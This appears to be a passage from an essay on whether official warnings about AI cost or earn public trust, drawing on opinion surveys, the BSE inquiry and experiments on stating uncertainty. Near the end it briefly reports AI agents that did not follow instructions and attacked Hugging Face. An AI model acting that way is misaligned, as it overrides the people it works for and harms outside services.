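Americans have tended to trust AI companies slightly more than their government. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), 41 per cent expressed at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies", compared with 26 per cent for the federal government. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found a smaller gap in a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 3.4 for companies and 3.1 for governments, both below the midpoint. These figures are too old to show whom Americans trust now, and neither comparison measures whether people believe what the government tells them about AI.

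Bullock and colleagues also looked at how trust and perceived risk relate to support for slowing AI development or banning its most advanced forms. For each attitude, the table shows how much support differed between people who scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) higher and otherwise similar people. The differences in support are also in standard deviations.

| Attitude | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
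|---|---|---|
| Seeing AI as risky | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear difference |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

In the raw answers, people who trusted the government more were less supportive of slowing AI down. They also tended to trust AI companies, and people who trust the companies see less need to restrain them. Trust in government was associated with more support for regulation only when Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar trust in companies and AI systems. Their measure of trust in government included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Without those questions, the association between trust in government and support for slowing AI fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

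In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people that the German government's press office commissioned in June 2023. About 90 per cent wanted legal requirements for AI. The analysis does not include trust, and its closest substitute for a judgement of the regulator is people's opinions of the EU's planned AI rules. Cremaschi and colleagues estimated that 60 per cent of those who found the rules too weak strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with 29 per cent of those who found them appropriate. Only about 23 per cent of people had heard of the rules, so many answers may reflect general unease more than knowledge of the law.

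### What these surveys cannot show

None of this shows that a warning changed anyone's trust. Both sets of researchers surveyed each person once and did not give randomly chosen groups different messages. Bullock and colleagues found, for example, that people who saw more risk in AI trusted AI companies less. That correlation could arise because frightening speeches made people suspicious of the companies, because people who already distrusted the companies found the speeches easier to believe, or because some people who had heard no speeches were wary of new technology.

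Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for causes, but in their results table they mark the hypothesis that trust in government "increases" support for regulation as "supported".

Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect answers that help to predict one another. One arrow runs from the fear that AI will become uncontrollable to opinions of the EU's rules. This could mean that fear makes people want stricter rules, but it could equally mean that people became afraid after hearing that the rules were weak. The researchers also ruled out some arrows in advance, including any that would let views about AI influence how people vote.

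*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports the results of asking 11 Americans a day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the 30 days before June 2026. The decline seems to have begun around April 2025, but the data don't show why or connect it to what officials were saying.

Jones also found that Republicans' support overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. He suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party is in charge. If so, an election could make the same warning more or less believable.

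### Changing only the speaker

Researchers could directly test how the speaker affects trust with a survey experiment. They would show everyone the same warning about AI, tell each person at random that it came from a minister, a university scientist or the head of an AI company, and then ask about all four kinds of trust.

Experiments of this kind on AI warnings seem very rare, if anyone has published one at all. The dial tests of July 2026 don't qualify, because everyone heard a script that cited the same AI executives. It is therefore unclear whether Burnham would have persuaded more people by letting the AI Security Institute's directors announce their own conclusions. The best available evidence on official warnings and reassurances comes from other subjects, such as disease, unemployment and nuclear power.

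### Reassurance about BSE

BSE, or mad cow disease, is the best-known British case of a government losing trust by reassuring people. The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, concluded that the government had believed the risk to humans was remote and had not lied, but that it had been preoccupied with preventing an "alarmist over-reaction". On 20 March 1996, the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. By the time the inquiry reported, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying, most of them young.

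The inquiry judged that the "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". The public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

The government had taken precautions in case BSE could kill people. But it had not told the public that this was possible, or even the people whose job was to enforce the precautions. The inquiry found that believing BSE was no threat to human life had affected how rigorously many people carried out the measures. An inspector who thinks a rule protects only cattle may well enforce it less strictly.

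A single case cannot show how much trust a franker government would have kept. News that beef could kill people would have shaken confidence in any government. Still, ministers would have had much less to retract if they had said "we think the risk is remote, but we are taking precautions in case we are wrong."

Sunak's October 2023 speech was closer to that sentence than to the BSE campaign, because he combined reassurance with a warning. His offer of "the peace of mind that we will keep you safe" was riskier, because he was promising a result he could not guarantee.

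Burnham's press release of November 2026 could also face this problem, even though it was a warning, because it left out the AI Security Institute's doubts about current safety techniques. If those techniques fail, people may ask why the release did not mention the doubts. Ministers could at least point to the letter published the same day, which is a better answer than their predecessors had in 1996.

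### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials may be tempted to hide their doubts for fear that admitting doubt will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website with 1,531. In one experiment, participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some saw only that number. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

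*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) did much the same with COVID-19 figures. It tested 10,519 people in 12 countries, then 2,309 in Britain. Some of those in Britain read a forecast of deaths for the coming week. The table shows how much trust changed, in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

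| Experiments | Form of uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four online experiments, various topics | Range | −0.15 | No clear effect |
| | Words | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| COVID-19 hospital care, 12 countries | Range | −0.11 | No clear effect |
| | Words | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| COVID-19 deaths, current and forecast, Britain | Range | No clear effect | No clear effect |
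| | Words | −0.25 | No clear effect |

Giving a range barely reduced trust. Describing the uncertainty in vague words reduced it more, but mostly affected trust in the number rather than in the people who produced it. On the BBC website, where readers saw a real article about unemployment, a range made no clear difference to either kind of trust. The claim that admitting uncertainty reduces trust is therefore mostly wrong for official statistics, provided that officials give a range. Stating uncertainty did not clearly raise trust in any of these experiments either.

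An average near zero can also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research by Johnson and Slovic on ranges in government statements about environmental health risks. In one study, equal numbers of participants agreed and disagreed that giving a range made the government seem honest, and about a third thought it made the government seem less competent.

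Official texts about AI contain arguments as well as numbers, so a study of whole messages may be more relevant. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr, Schneider and colleagues took British government texts promoting COVID-19 vaccines and a new nuclear power station. They rewrote each to include both risks and benefits, along with uncertainties, the quality of the evidence and corrections of likely misunderstandings. Participants did not learn who had produced the texts.

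The 1,959 people who read either the balanced or the persuasive text about vaccines trusted the two versions about equally. For nuclear power, the 1,034 participants trusted the balanced version and its producers slightly more (by 0.17 and 0.20 standard deviations respectively). On both subjects, the balanced version gained trust mainly among readers who were initially neutral or sceptical. Readers of the persuasive nuclear text trusted it less but were more likely to support the power station. A government may therefore have to choose between gaining support for a policy now and being trusted later.

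Both persuasive texts promoted a technology, and nobody rewrote a one-sided warning to make it more balanced, so the results apply more directly to ministers who praise AI than to those who warn about it.

Weaker evidence comes from people who had already lost trust. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* covers 763 people who were hesitant about vaccines. About a third said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical, and most of these thought it had left out important information, including about uncertainties and harms. However, people are not always right about why they changed their minds, and some may have wanted a respectable reason for a decision they had already made.

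### Uncertainty without statistics

The BBC's readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent with a range from 3.7 to 4.1 per cent. No official can give a range like that for an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count. The AI Security Institute's directors had to express their uncertainty in words, calling themselves "highly uncertain". In the experiments, verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more than numerical ranges did.

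The British COVID-19 experiment is the closest of these to a warning about AI because it included a forecast. People who saw no caveat thought the forecast was less certain than the current figure but trusted it just as much. They seem to have accepted that the future is uncertain, and they might accept uncertainty in warnings about AI too. But the forecast covered only one week and relied on daily records of deaths. Kerr and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which giving future COVID-19 deaths as a range lowered trust in scientists.

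A more serious difference is that uncertainty about AI often appears as disagreement among experts. Conflicting or changing information has reduced credibility in some other experiments, according to the 2022 paper on vaccines and nuclear power. An official who says "some experts expect disaster and others think it impossible" might therefore lose more trust than a statistician who gives a range.

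The experiments do not settle whether admitting uncertainty about AI reduces trust. If it does, officials might limit the loss by being specific about what they don't know. For example, "We cannot tell whether these safeguards will work on next year's models, because nobody has tested them on models that capable" is more informative than "there is some uncertainty". This suggestion is only a guess based on the finding that vague words did worst, and it needs testing.

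### Do failed warnings cost trust?

The opposite fear is that people stop listening to officials whose warnings do not come true. None of these experiments tested this, because they measured trust right after participants read a text. The British participants who read a forecast for the coming week would have been ideal for such a test, but Kerr and colleagues did not report asking them again after that week.

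Simple arithmetic shows how much trust a failed warning *ought* to cost. Suppose a minister puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10 per cent, while a critic puts it at 1 per cent. A voter thinks that either is equally likely to be right. If nothing happens for ten years, the chance that the minister was right becomes:

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48 per cent

The voter should therefore trust the minister's estimate only slightly less than before. If the catastrophe does happen, the chance that the critic was right falls much further:

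0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 9 per cent

So a false reassurance should reduce trust far more than a failed warning, which fits the BSE case. But this depends on the minister having given a low probability. If she had put the chance of a catastrophe at 90 per cent, the decade without one would have reduced the chance that she was right to about 9 per cent. Repeated warnings would also reduce her credibility. After five separate warnings of 10 per cent, none of which came true, the chance that she was right would be about 38 per cent.

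When an official warns of a disaster that doesn't happen, many voters may remember only that the official predicted it and nothing happened. In 2023 the government adviser Matt Clifford warned that AI might be able to kill many people within two years. No such disaster occurred in that time. He had predicted possible threats rather than deaths, but few people who remember the headline will make that distinction.

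A warning may also look wrong because it prevented the harm it described. If Burnham's proposed agreement led companies to fix a dangerous flaw, the public would see only that the "tipping point" had never come. He gave no date or probability, so his prediction can't obviously fail, but people also can't check whether he was right.

People can judge hurricane forecasts by comparing years of them with the weather that followed, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes. A warning of human extinction can never gain trust by coming true, because nobody would survive to see that it was right. Meanwhile, each year without a catastrophe counts slightly against the warning.

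Smaller events can partly substitute for a track record. For example, the UN panel's warning that AI agents might not follow instructions came out ten days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anyone who noticed had some reason to take the panel more seriously.

Officials could create more such tests. For example, the AI Security Institute could publish the length of the longest hacking task it expects the best AI model to complete by the following summer. If it were right several years in a row, people would have good reason to trust its judgement of what AI can do, though not necessarily its judgement of whether humans will stay in control.
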